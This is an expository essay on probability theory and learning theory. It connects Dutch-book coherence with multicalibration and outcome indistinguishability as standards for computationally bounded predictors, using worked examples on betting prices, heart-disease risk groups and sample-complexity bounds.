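# Multicalibration and Outcome Indistinguishability as Coherence for Bounded Reasoners

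## Probabilities as betting prices, and why bounded reasoners cannot be fully coherent

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are standards for judging probabilistic predictions, introduced by theoretical computer scientists in 2018 and 2021 respectively. Both require that no computation in a fixed, limited class reveal a systematic error in the predictions. Coherence is an older standard, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s as a condition on a rational person's betting odds. It requires that nobody be able to combine bets at those odds so that the person loses whatever happens. The two traditions developed separately, one close to machine learning and the other in philosophy and statistics, but both can be read as answers to the question of who can make money from a reasoner's probabilities.

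### Prices and Dutch books

Suppose a share pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't. On the betting interpretation, a reasoner who gives rain a probability of 0.6 is willing to buy or sell that share at 0.60. The reasoner considers this price fair because, for a buyer, a 0.6 chance of gaining 0.40 balances a 0.4 chance of losing 0.60. The other party, traditionally a bookie, chooses which shares to trade, how many, and whether to buy or sell.

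Suppose the same reasoner also prices "no rain" at 0.60. The bookie sells the reasoner one share of each for a total of 1.20. Exactly one share pays out 1, so the reasoner loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. (If both prices were 0.40, the bookie would instead buy both shares for 0.80 and collect 1.) This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair at the reasoner's own prices but together lose the reasoner money in every possible world. A possible world is a logically consistent assignment of true or false to the claims. A reasoner is coherent if no Dutch book exists against it.

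By de Finetti's theorem, a reasoner is coherent if and only if there is a probability distribution over the possible worlds under which the price of each claim equals the total probability of the worlds where it is true. If such a distribution exists, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under it, and so does every finite combination of bets. A combination that lost in every world would have a negative average, so no such combination exists and the reasoner is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this direction of the theorem to Lehman and Kemeny, who proved it independently in 1955.

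The other half uses geometry. The prices of n claims form a point with n coordinates. Each possible world is also a point, with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one, and the coherent set consists of all weighted averages of these world points. For rain and its negation, the worlds are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent set is the line segment between them, which contains all pairs of prices that add up to 1. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies above that segment and (0.4, 0.4) lies below it. Whenever a point lies outside the coherent set, a flat boundary (a line in this case, a plane or its analogue with more claims) separates the two, and the boundary's coefficients give the number of shares of each claim the bookie should trade.

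Incoherence is a matter of degree, measured by how far the prices are from the coherent set. If the bookie buys xᵢ shares of claim i at price qᵢ, with negative numbers for sales, the profit in world w is the sum of xᵢ(wᵢ − qᵢ), and the guaranteed profit is the smallest value of that sum over all worlds. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a short proof of a known result that when the bookie has one share to trade in total, the best guaranteed profit equals the distance from the prices to the nearest coherent prices, where distance is the largest change in any single price. In the rain example, the bookie makes 0.10 per share traded, and the nearest coherent prices are (0.5, 0.5), a move of 0.10 in each.

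Incoherence is already harder to see with three claims. Suppose the reasoner prices "it rains" at 0.8, "the match is off" at 0.3, and "if it rains, the match is off" at 0.6, reading the conditional as "either it stays dry or the match is off". Any two of these prices are compatible, so a bookie who could combine only two claims at a time would find no sure profit. But the three together are incoherent, because the conditional is true only if it stays dry, which has probability 0.2, or the match is off, which has probability 0.3, so its price should be at most 0.5. A bookie can exploit this by selling the reasoner the conditional and the rain share for 1.40 and buying the match share for 0.30. The reasoner then pays a net 1.10 for bets that never return more than 1.

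An incoherent reasoner will not necessarily lose money. It can decline to bet, it may never meet a clever bookie, and a bookie who takes the wrong side of the bets gives it a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these possibilities and concludes that the losses incoherence leads to cannot be what is wrong with it. The theorem shows that the reasoner's prices contradict one another and leave it open to a sure loss, and the size of that loss measures the contradiction.

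### The bookie who knows one more logical fact

Eells observes in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* that the bookie needs logical and mathematical skill, but no more factual knowledge than the reasoner. This is part of the argument's appeal, because a book that requires no inside information about the weather must reflect a fault in the prices themselves. It also puts the standard out of reach for bounded reasoners, because the bookie can exploit logical and mathematical facts they have not worked out.

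*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A reasoner who has not computed the digit might sensibly pay 0.10 for a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, and sell it for the same price. A bookie who has run a program to compute the digit can buy the share if the digit is a 7, or sell it if the digit is anything else. Because the digit is the same in every possible world, the reasoner is certain to lose, so this single bet is a Dutch book. If the claim is true, the laws of probability require the reasoner to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* credits Eells with the objection that a bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't, so only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe.

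*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, first published in 1967) describes the same difficulty in terms of cost. Someone who must bet money on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, lists ordinary lapses from this standard, such as complaining about the change after miscounting it and making a stupid move at chess.

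Hacking's remedy is to replace logical possibility with personal possibility. A sentence is possible for a person who does not know it to be false, and someone can know p, and know that p implies q, without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. The bookie is not allowed to know more than the reasoner does. Eells thinks this leaves almost nothing of the coherence requirement. If the reasoner has not noticed an incoherence, the bookie has not noticed it either, so the reasoner counts as rational merely by being unaware of the problem, and the standard gets weaker the less the reasoner thinks.

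The philosopher Daniel Garber proposes instead to keep the full demand only within a chosen formal language. Eells objects that this draws the line in the wrong place. If the language is propositional logic, the reasoner must be certain of tautologies too long for anyone to read, yet may doubt that everything red is red, because that trivial truth involves a quantifier. Eells suggests that the line between the logical facts a reasoner must see and those it may miss should depend on how complex the facts are, or else that rationality should come in degrees according to where the line falls. Eells left the measure of complexity for others to supply, and computer science has one.

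### What it costs to check

In a rich enough language, no algorithm can decide in general whether a sentence is a logical truth. Propositional logic is the more instructive case, because there an algorithm can always decide this given enough time.

*Probabilistic Satisfiability* (Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou, 1988) studies the problem of deciding whether a set of prices is coherent. There are n basic facts, each true or false, and m claims, each an "or" of basic facts or their negations. Every claim has a price. By de Finetti's theorem, the prices are coherent exactly when some probability distribution over the 2ⁿ possible worlds produces all of them. With 300 basic facts, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible worlds.

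They proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a quick method of finding solutions would yield one for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. ("Quick" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.) If any distribution fits the prices, then so does one that gives positive probability to at most m + 1 worlds. That distribution is short enough to check quickly, whereas one over all 10⁹⁰ worlds would be too long to write down. The problem is as hard as the others because when every price is 1, it becomes satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a set of claims can all be true together.

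The difficulty remains even when each claim mentions at most two basic facts, where ordinary satisfiability is easy. For example, suppose each radio mast in a network must use one of three frequencies, and neighbouring masts must use different ones. A reasoner with no view about any particular mast gives each frequency a price of 1/3, and is certain that no mast uses two frequencies at once and that no two neighbours share one. If these prices are coherent, every world with positive probability gives each mast exactly one frequency, because the mast's three prices add up to 1 and the three claims exclude one another. Neighbours also have different frequencies in every such world, so the network has a valid assignment. Conversely, rotating the frequencies in any valid assignment gives two more, and a weight of 1/3 on each of the three reproduces the prices. The prices are therefore coherent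 exactly when the network can be coloured with three colours, and deciding whether it can is NP-complete.

The bookie faces the same difficulty. A candidate book is a short list of numbers of shares, but to be sure that it wins in every world, the bookie must find the world where it does worst. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that this amounts to another NP-complete problem, finding the truth assignment that satisfies clauses of the greatest total weight. Incoherent prices could be public for years without anyone knowing how to profit from them.

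The P versus NP question is whether NP-complete problems have quick algorithms. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists.

Dragonevskiy concludes from the hardness of checking that a bounded agent can be coherent only by degrees. This inference also needs the premise that the agent has commitments to respect, because coherence alone is easy to achieve. A reasoner can pick one world at random and price every claim at 1 or 0 according to whether it is true there. No bookie can make a Dutch book against that reasoner in propositional logic, but its prices are useless. Coherence becomes hard when the reasoner must also respect commitments such as the rules about the masts. To be certain of the rules and still coherent, it has to put its weight on worlds that obey them, which requires knowing whether any exist. Anyone with substantive beliefs takes on such commitments, so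 bounded reasoners with such beliefs cannot be fully coherent.

### Observers with limited computing power

Complexity theory typically models a limited observer by choosing a class of computations and asking what anyone confined to that class could notice. The limit may be on running time or on circuit size, which is the number of logic gates in a fixed circuit for inputs of a given length. Two sources of data, X and Z, are computationally indistinguishable to a class if every algorithm A in it outputs 1 about equally often on both, so that Pr[A(X) = 1] and Pr[A(Z) = 1] differ by less than some small ε.

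Pseudorandom strings are the classic example. A generator takes 256 truly random bits and stretches them into a million. At most 2²⁵⁶ different strings can come out, a vanishing fraction of all strings of that length, so the output is very far from random. An observer with unlimited time could run the generator on every seed, see whether the string turned up, and almost never be wrong. If the generator is good, though, no efficient algorithm does noticeably better than a coin toss at telling its output from real randomness. (That good generators exist is an assumption. A proof would settle P versus NP, because if P equalled NP an efficient algorithm could find the seed.)

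The same reasoning applies to prediction. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a predictor may have a large squared error because Nature, the process behind the outcomes, is truly random, or because Nature is deterministic but so complex that it looks random to every predictor under consideration. The size of the error does not distinguish the two cases. For an observer who cannot compute the remote digits of π, those digits are like coin tosses, and 0.10 is a good price for a bet that a given digit is 7.

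Limiting the bookie's computing power does not by itself protect a reasoner on any single claim, because even a tiny program can have the 87,653rd digit of π written into it. But a small, fast program cannot answer a billion such questions correctly unless the answers follow a pattern it can compute. This is a reason to judge a bounded reasoner by its average error over many cases, and calibration is the oldest standard of that kind.

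### The calibrated forecaster

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days when the forecast is a 60% chance of rain, on 10% of the days when it is 10%, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. More generally, a predictor is a function p that assigns each case x a probability p(x) that its outcome y will be 1. It is calibrated if, for every value v that p takes, the average of y over the cases with p(x) = v is v.

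This is also a statement about bets. Say the forecaster announces 60% on a hundred days and it rains on 45 of them. A bettor who sold one rain share on each of those days took in 60 and paid out 45. Gopalan and Hu show that the usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error, is exactly the most a bettor can earn per case when the bettor sees only the announced probability and trades at most one share each time. The bettor can profit without a Dutch book. The forecaster's prices for rain and no rain may add up to 1 every day, and the bettor isn't certain to win on any given day. The profit comes from how often it rains, which can't be worked out by logic alone.

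Calibration is a very weak standard for forecasts. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, despite ignoring each day's weather. A bettor who knew the season could profit by buying in the wet season and selling in the dry one, but calibration considers only bettors who use nothing but the price. The Dutch-book standard considers bettors who know every truth of logic. Between these extremes are bettors who can look at the case and compute something about it in reasonable time. Garrabrant and colleagues built their logical induction criterion on traders of roughly that kind, and multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability use tests with similar limits. These approaches raise the question of how much of coherence remains when only efficient tests count.

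## Multicalibration: calibrated predictions in every group that a simple computation can pick out

A calibrated predictor can give every person the wrong risk. Suppose a clinic predicts heart disease in a population made up of four equally common types of people. The true risk is 0.1 for people who are neither old nor smokers, 0.3 for those who are only old, 0.5 for those who only smoke, and 0.9 for old smokers. A predictor that gives everybody 0.45 is perfectly calibrated, because 45% of the population falls ill. But 70% of the smokers fall ill, so 0.45 is far too low for them. Multicalibration rules out such errors by requiring a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap and be very numerous.

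### Which groups count

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. In one example, a bank predicts who will repay a mortgage. If people in a poor community are unlikely to repay on average, a learning algorithm may give all of them the same low probability and improve its predictions for other people instead. Those predictions can be calibrated within the community and still lead the bank to reject members who would have repaid. To protect them, the predictions must also be right on average among the qualified members.

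Requiring this of every possible subgroup would be too strict, because anyone can wait for the outcomes and then form a group that did better than predicted by collecting the people who repaid. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who does this, which leaves it unclear whether the predictor was careless or the members were lucky. They count an error only if a computation from some fixed class could have picked out the group beforehand, using the data about each person. The class might contain all conjunctions of four attributes, all small decision trees or, at the extreme, all circuits of polynomial size. Whether a predictor's mistake counts thus depends on the complexity of the group, much as Eells wanted the logical facts a reasoner must see to depend on their complexity.

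Competing fairness standards require equal error rates, so that people who repay receive the same average prediction in every community. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object with a weather example. A forecaster gives each of ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city, yet the sunny days had an 80% forecast of rain in the first city and a 20% forecast in the second. This difference isn't a flaw in the forecasts, because nobody could tell the sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

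Multicalibration does not correct faults in the data. If the bank's records contain nothing that separates the qualified members of the community from the rest, no computation on those records can pick them out, and giving the whole community the same low prediction can still satisfy multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept this limit, and they also accept that past injustice may justify departing from accurate predictions. Their standard covers only the errors that arise when an algorithm learns from the data it is given.

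### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let g(x) be 1 if case x belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and let E stand for the average over the cases that Nature produces. A predictor p is multiaccurate, with error at most α, if

|E[g(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ α for every group g in the collection.

When α is zero, the average prediction equals the average outcome in every group. If the groups in the clinic are "everyone", "smokers" and "old", the constant prediction 0.45 is not multiaccurate, because it is too low for smokers by 0.25 on average. A predictor that gives the four types 0.05, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85 is exactly multiaccurate, although each prediction is off by 0.05. It is too low for old smokers and too high for young smokers by the same amount, so the errors cancel among smokers, as they do in the other two groups.

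The errors that cancel can be much larger. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a group in which everyone has a true risk of 1/2, but the predictor assigns a risk of 1 to half of them and 0 to the other half. The average prediction is correct, but each individual prediction is far too confident.

Multicalibration prevents this by comparing averages separately for each value of the prediction. For every group g and every value v that the predictor uses within g,

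E[y | g(x) = 1 and p(x) = v] = v.

The predictor with values 0.05, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.85 fails because it gives each type a different value, and that value differs from the type's average outcome. With these three groups, the only predictor based on age and smoking that passes exactly is the one that gives all four types their true risks.

Both standards multiply the error y − p(x) by test functions. Multiaccuracy uses functions g(x) that depend on the case alone, while multicalibration multiplies g(x) by a function that is 1 when the prediction is v and 0 otherwise. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines standards between the two by multiplying g(x) by powers of the prediction. The first step beyond multiaccuracy, the test function g(x)p(x), excludes overconfidence. A predictor that passes this test cannot have a larger average squared prediction within a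 group than the true probabilities have. The predictor that gives half the group 1 and half 0 fails, because its average squared prediction is 1/2, whereas the true risks give 1/4.

No finite sample can confirm exact equality, so a usable definition must allow some error. A group may also be so small that the sample contains hardly any of its members, so Hébert-Johnson and colleagues consider only groups that make up at least a fraction γ of the population. Even in a large group, a predictor may use thousands of different values, some for only one person. They therefore divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ. The members of a group whose predictions lie in the same interval form a category. The average prediction in each category must be within α of the average outcome, unless the category contains less than a fraction αλ of the group. There are only 1/λ intervals, so the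 exempt categories together contain at most a fraction α of the group.

The allowed error in a category is proportional to its size. If the limit were instead a fixed share of the whole population, a predictor could spread its predictions over so many values that no category was large enough for its error to exceed the limit.

More recent work mostly uses a single number, the multicalibration error. For each group it adds up the errors at all the values, ignoring their signs, and then takes the worst group:

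max over g of Σᵥ |E[g(x)·1{p(x) = v}·(y − v)]|,

where 1{p(x) = v} is 1 if the prediction is v and 0 otherwise. Spreading predictions over many values no longer helps, because the small errors add up. But this measure weights each group by its size. A predictor with a multicalibration error of 0.01 can say anything it likes about a group that makes up 1% of the population. For an average error of at most α in a group of size γ, the multicalibration error has to be about αγ.

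### Audit, correct, repeat

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed how to learn a multicalibrated predictor by repeated correction:

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, such as 1/2.
2. For every category that is large enough, compare the average prediction with the average outcome.
3. If they differ by more than α in some category, add the difference to every prediction in it, cutting off at 0 and 1. Then go back to step 2.
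4. If no category is off by more than α, replace the predictions in each interval by their average and stop.

In the clinic, six corrections are enough when we start from a constant prediction of 0.45 and set the error tolerance to zero. The last column gives the mean squared distance between the predictions and the true risks. It starts at 0.0875.

| Group | Old prediction | People moved | New prediction | Distance afterwards |
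|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.45 | All smokers | 0.7 | 0.05625 |
| Everyone | 0.45 | All non-smokers | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Old | 0.7 | Old smokers | 0.9 | 0.015 |
| Old | 0.2 | Old non-smokers | 0.3 | 0.0125 |
| Everyone | 0.7 | Young smokers | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| Everyone | 0.2 | Young non-smokers | 0.1 | 0 |

The second correction applies to the group "everyone", but it changes only the non-smokers' prediction because they are the only people still at 0.45. Similarly, the fifth correction changes only the young smokers' prediction. The list has no group consisting of young smokers, but the algorithm still finds their risk because they are the only people left at 0.7 once the old smokers have moved to 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.15, the process would correct the smokers in the same way but leave all non-smokers at 0.2.

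To prove that the process always stops, let p*(x) be the probability with which Nature produces outcome 1 in case x. (If Nature is deterministic, p*(x) is 0 or 1.) Every correction reduces the distance E[(p*(x) − p(x))²], although the learner cannot compute this distance because it does not know p*. Take a category that contains a fraction β of the population and in which the predictions are too low by δ on average. Adding δ to a prediction changes its squared distance from (p* − p)² to (p* − p − δ)², a fall of 2δ(p* − p) − δ². Since p* − p averages δ over the category, the average fall is 2δ² − δ² = δ², and the distance for the whole population falls by βδ². The same holds if the predictions are too high. Cutting a prediction off at 0 or 1 never moves it further from p*. The first correction in the table changes the predictions for half the population by 0.25, so the distance falls by 0.5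 × 0.25² = 0.03125.

The algorithm corrects a category only if it is off by more than α and contains at least αλγ of the population, so each correction reduces the distance by at least α³λγ. If the first prediction is 1/2, the distance starts at 1/4 or less, and it is never negative, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(4α³λγ) corrections. This is 25,000 if all three parameters are 0.1. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove the same bound, up to a constant factor, for a learner that estimates the averages from a sample.

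This bound doesn't depend on the number of groups or on how complicated Nature is. Each correction adds a small piece to the program that computes the predictions. This piece checks whether the case is in the group and the current prediction is in the interval, and if so adds a constant to the prediction. If circuits of size s can pick out the groups, a circuit of size about s/(α⁴γ) can therefore compute a multicalibrated predictor. This circuit is larger than any one of the tests it has to pass, but only by a factor that depends on the required accuracy. So a reasoner of limited size can meet this standard even in a world too complex for it to understand, if it can find the violations.

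Multicalibrating an existing predictor makes it at most slightly less accurate. Suppose a neural network already makes good predictions h. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues add to the list of groups the sets of people to whom h gives similar values. The multicalibrated predictor's mean squared distance from the truth then exceeds that of h by at most about 6α. If the new predictions differ a lot from h, they are also much more accurate.

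*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) points out that repeatedly rounding predictions to intervals is a nuisance in practice. A newer method instead trains decision trees on the current errors over several rounds, with the current prediction as an additional input. The trees find the groups themselves, so nobody has to list them. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, report that the method already runs at web scale. They prove that, if each round fits its trees well enough, the smallest multicalibration error reached on the training data in T rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Their experiments show that further rounds can make predictions on new data worse, so one should stop early.

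### What simple groups miss

Suppose each person has trait A with probability 1/2 and, independently, trait B with probability 1/2. The outcome is 1 if the person has exactly one of the two traits (the exclusive-or of A and B) and 0 otherwise. Let the groups be everyone, the people with A, those without A, those with B and those without B. The constant prediction 1/2 is then exactly multicalibrated. Among people with A, for example, the half who lack B have outcome 1. The algorithm therefore stops without correcting the prediction, even though the two traits determine each person's outcome and every prediction is off by 1/2.

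If the list also contains the group of people with both traits, the algorithm can start correcting its predictions. It first changes the prediction for that group to 0. The outcome is 1 for two thirds of the remaining people, so their prediction becomes 2/3. Among the people at 2/3, everyone with A has outcome 1, and so does everyone with B, so the algorithm moves both groups to 1. The people left at 2/3 have neither trait and their outcome is 0, so the algorithm moves them to 0, and all the predictions are right.

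The same problem arises with more traits. Suppose the outcome is 1 if a person has an odd number of five independent traits. Someone who knows only four of them still has even odds of guessing the outcome, so a constant prediction of 1/2 is calibrated in every group defined by a conjunction of four traits. At a price of 1/2, a bettor who can count all five traits gains 1/2 on every share, while bettors who can use only four break even on average. For them, 1/2 is as good a price as 0.10 is for a bet on a remote digit of π. Outcome indistinguishability, an equivalent standard, makes this dependence on the observer explicit.

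### The cost of finding a violation

Few corrections are needed, but each one requires finding a group where the predictions are off. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, and 40 traits can be combined by exclusive-or into about a trillion groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues asked when a faster search is possible and found that the search problem is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to weak agnostic learning, a known problem in learning theory.

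A weak agnostic learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. Each group corresponds to a function that is 1 inside the group and −1 outside. If one of these functions has a correlation of at least ρ with the labels, the learner must return some function with a correlation of at least τ. The returned function need not correspond to any group in the class. The learner is called "weak" because τ may be much smaller than ρ, and "agnostic" because it requires no assumption about where the labels come from.

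Such a learner can do the auditing. The algorithm takes the cases with predictions in one interval and first corrects their overall average. It then labels each of them with half its error, (p(x) − y)/2, and labels all other cases 0. If a group is miscalibrated in this interval, it correlates with the labels or with their negatives, so the learner returns a function h that does so too. Subtracting a suitable multiple of h from the predictions in the interval reduces the squared distance by an amount of order τ². The earlier counting argument therefore still works, even if h is not on the list of groups.

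Conversely, anyone who can learn multicalibrated predictors can do weak agnostic learning. Given a set of labels, learn a multicalibrated predictor of the labels and return the sign of its prediction. Wherever the prediction is v, the labels average about v, so a function with the sign of v has an average product of |v| with them. If the labels in some large group have an average well away from zero, calibration within the group keeps the predictions there away from zero too, and the signs correlate with the labels. (If the average over everyone is far from zero, a constant function will do.)

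Agnostic learning is known to be hard. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the equivalence implies that any algorithm that learns multicalibrated predictors for every class must, for some classes, take at least as long as some fixed power of the number of groups. To pass every test in a class, a reasoner must be able to search the class, which can be much harder than running any one of the tests.

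Measuring a given predictor's multicalibration error can be harder than learning a multicalibrated predictor. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the learner a subroutine that finds the group that best matches a set of weighted cases. With this subroutine, the learner can produce a multicalibrated predictor in polynomial time. But for some classes of groups where the subroutine is very fast, even approximating the multicalibration error of a given predictor is NP-hard. The error adds up the sizes of a single group's violations across all predicted values, and the predictions may be too high at one value and too low at another. The auditor therefore has to search for the group and the pattern of high and low predictions together.

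A learner can avoid this search by aiming for swap multicalibration, a stronger standard that allows a different worst group at each value. It can then check each value separately, and a small swap error guarantees a small multicalibration error. But an auditor who finds a large swap error in someone else's predictor still does not know whether the predictor's multicalibration error is large.

### How much data it takes

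Estimating the average of one fixed test to within ε requires a number of cases proportional to 1/ε². The chance of a misleading sample shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, so the number of cases needed to estimate many tests at once grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests. Going from a thousand tests to a trillion multiplies that logarithm by four.

As the algorithm makes corrections, the categories it examines depend on its current predictions, which depend on earlier results from the same data, so it could fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevented this with techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much the answers depend on any single case. Their algorithm needs a number of cases proportional to log|G|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5), apart from smaller logarithmic factors, where |G| is the number of groups.

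For any finite list of tests T, even tests that depend on the prediction, about log|T|/ε² cases are enough to learn a predictor that passes them all with error ε. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026), in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning*, derive this from an algorithm that predicts against an imaginary bettor. Multicalibration takes more cases. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a multicalibration error of ε requires about 1/ε³ cases, and that this many are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of groups is at most some fixed power of 1/ε. For the same measure of error, the original algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ cases and later ones 1/ε⁴. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, 1/ε³ is a million cases and 1/ε² is ten thousand.

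The difference arises because the definition implicitly includes many tests. A sum of absolute values equals the largest total obtainable by choosing a plus or minus sign for each term. The multicalibration error of a group g is therefore the largest average of g(x)σ(p(x))(y − p(x)) over all functions σ that map each prediction value to +1 or −1, and each σ is a separate test. To keep rounding errors below ε, the predictor needs about 1/ε different values, which gives about 2^(1/ε) sign patterns for each group. The logarithm of the total number of tests is then roughly 1/ε + log|G|. Dividing by ε² gives 1/ε³ + (log|G|)/ε², so the number of groups matters much less than the number of sign patterns.

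This calculation shows that 1/ε³ cases are enough. To show that this many are needed, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a population with about 1/ε kinds of cases, whose risks rise in steps. Each step may be higher or lower by an amount of order ε, according to a hidden pattern. A collection of groups whose number grows only like a power of log(1/ε) can stand in for every division of the steps into an upper and a lower part. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups must be nearly right about every step, so its predictions reveal the pattern. Detecting a shift of ε in one risk takes about 1/ε² cases, and there are about 1/ε risks to check, so finding the pattern takes about 1/ε³ cases in total.

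If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the number of samples needed drops back to the order of 1/ε². With k groups there are at most 2^k combinations of memberships, and a learner can predict the average outcome for each combination. Plain calibration needs even fewer samples, because the learner only has to estimate the overall average.

In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) study a compromise that requires multiaccuracy on the groups but calibration only for the population as a whole. This is enough for many applications, and it takes about 1/ε^2.5 cases when the number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε. The predictor has to randomise to reach this rate, so the same patient may get slightly different predictions on different occasions. With few groups, a predictor that always gives the same patient the same prediction needs about 1/ε^2.67 cases. Randomising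 does not bring a similar reduction in the number of cases needed for full multicalibration.

Limited computing power can increase the amount of data a learner needs. A learner with enough computing power to go through all the groups needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² cases, where d, the VC dimension, measures the richness of the class and plays the role of log|G|. Okoroafor shows that a learner that can reach the groups only through polynomially many calls to the search subroutine needs about d/ε³ cases when d is at least about 1/ε. If d is 1/ε², this learner needs about 1/ε⁵ cases instead of 1/ε⁴.

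Predicting several linked quantities also takes more data. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) considers quantities that build on one another, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. Predicting k of them takes about 1/ε^(k+2) samples, so predicting all three takes about 1/ε⁵. The mean can't always be left out to save data, because predictions of the variance alone may be impossible to multicalibrate. If one patient always stays one day and another always stays two, the variance is zero for each but 1/4 for the two together, so no set of variance predictions can be right for each patient and also for the pair.

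### Forecasting one case at a time

All these results assume that the cases are a random sample and that future cases will resemble them. In the online version, cases arrive one at a time, the forecaster must predict each outcome before seeing it, and an adversary may choose the outcomes. A group's error after T rounds is the sum of one term for each prediction value. Each term is the absolute value of the sum of prediction minus outcome over the group's rounds with that value.

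A total error of about T^(2/3) over T rounds is achievable. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) explains this rate by considering a forecaster who knows the true probability each time and rounds it to one of m values. Rounding adds an error of up to 1/m per round, or T/m in total. If the forecaster uses each value T/m times, the outcomes at that value deviate by chance from their expected total by about √(T/m), which adds up to √(mT) over the m values. The two errors balance at T^(2/3) when m is about T^(1/3). A minimax argument shows that a forecaster who does not know the probabilities can do as well. *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same rate without going through the groups one by one, given an online agnostic learner.

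For plain calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better than T^(2/3) by misstating the probabilities so that past chance deviations cancel. The best possible rate is unknown, but it is at least T^0.54389. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three groups are enough to remove this advantage. In its construction, the forecaster sees the true probability of each outcome. The first group contains the rounds where the forecast is clearly above that probability, the second those where it is clearly below, and the third those where it is close. A forecaster who often departs from the true probabilities builds up errors of one sign in the first or second group, and one who mostly reports them cannot cancel the chance deviations in the third, so the total error is at least of order T^(2/3) in both cases.

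If the groups may depend only on the case, no fixed number of them has this effect, because the forecaster can run a separate copy of the best plain calibration method for each combination of memberships. The same paper shows that about log³T such groups are enough to force a total error of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. This is an average error of T^(−1/3) per round, so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds. Multicalibration therefore takes as many cases against an adversary as it does from a random sample, up to logarithmic factors, whereas plain calibration is strictly harder against an adversary.

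## Outcome indistinguishability: predictions that efficient tests cannot refute

Multicalibration describes a limited observer indirectly, through a list of groups that the observer can pick out. Outcome indistinguishability (OI) includes the observer in its definition, as an algorithm that examines cases and outcomes for signs that the predictions are wrong. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020; conference version 2021) introduced the idea to give a meaning to the probabilities of events that happen only once. If a program predicts five-year survival from a patient's age and the shape of a tumour, many patients have the same inputs, and a prediction of 80% can mean that 80% of those patients survive. If the inputs include the patient's whole genome, hardly any two patients match, so there is no such percentage to compare the prediction with.

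Dwork and colleagues instead use the predictions to simulate outcomes. In the simulation, each patient independently survives with the predicted probability. The predictions are good enough if no algorithm in a chosen class can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

### The definition

A distinguisher A is an algorithm that receives a case x and an outcome and outputs 0 or 1. Let y be the real outcome of x, and let ỹ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability p(x). The predictor p satisfies OI for a class of distinguishers, with error at most ε, if

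|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every A in the class.

The real and simulated data use cases from the same source, so A can tell them apart only by their outcomes. The quantity on the left is the distinguisher's advantage. In stronger versions of the definition, A also has some access to the predictor.

Dwork and colleagues explain the idea with a deterministic Nature that gives half of all cases outcome 1 and the other half outcome 0. If the two halves are easy to tell apart, a learner can predict nearly every outcome. But suppose no efficient observer can guess a case's outcome noticeably better than chance. For example, each case might be an encrypted yes-or-no message, with outcome 1 if the message is "yes". Then a predictor that assigns every case probability 1/2 satisfies OI for all efficient distinguishers.

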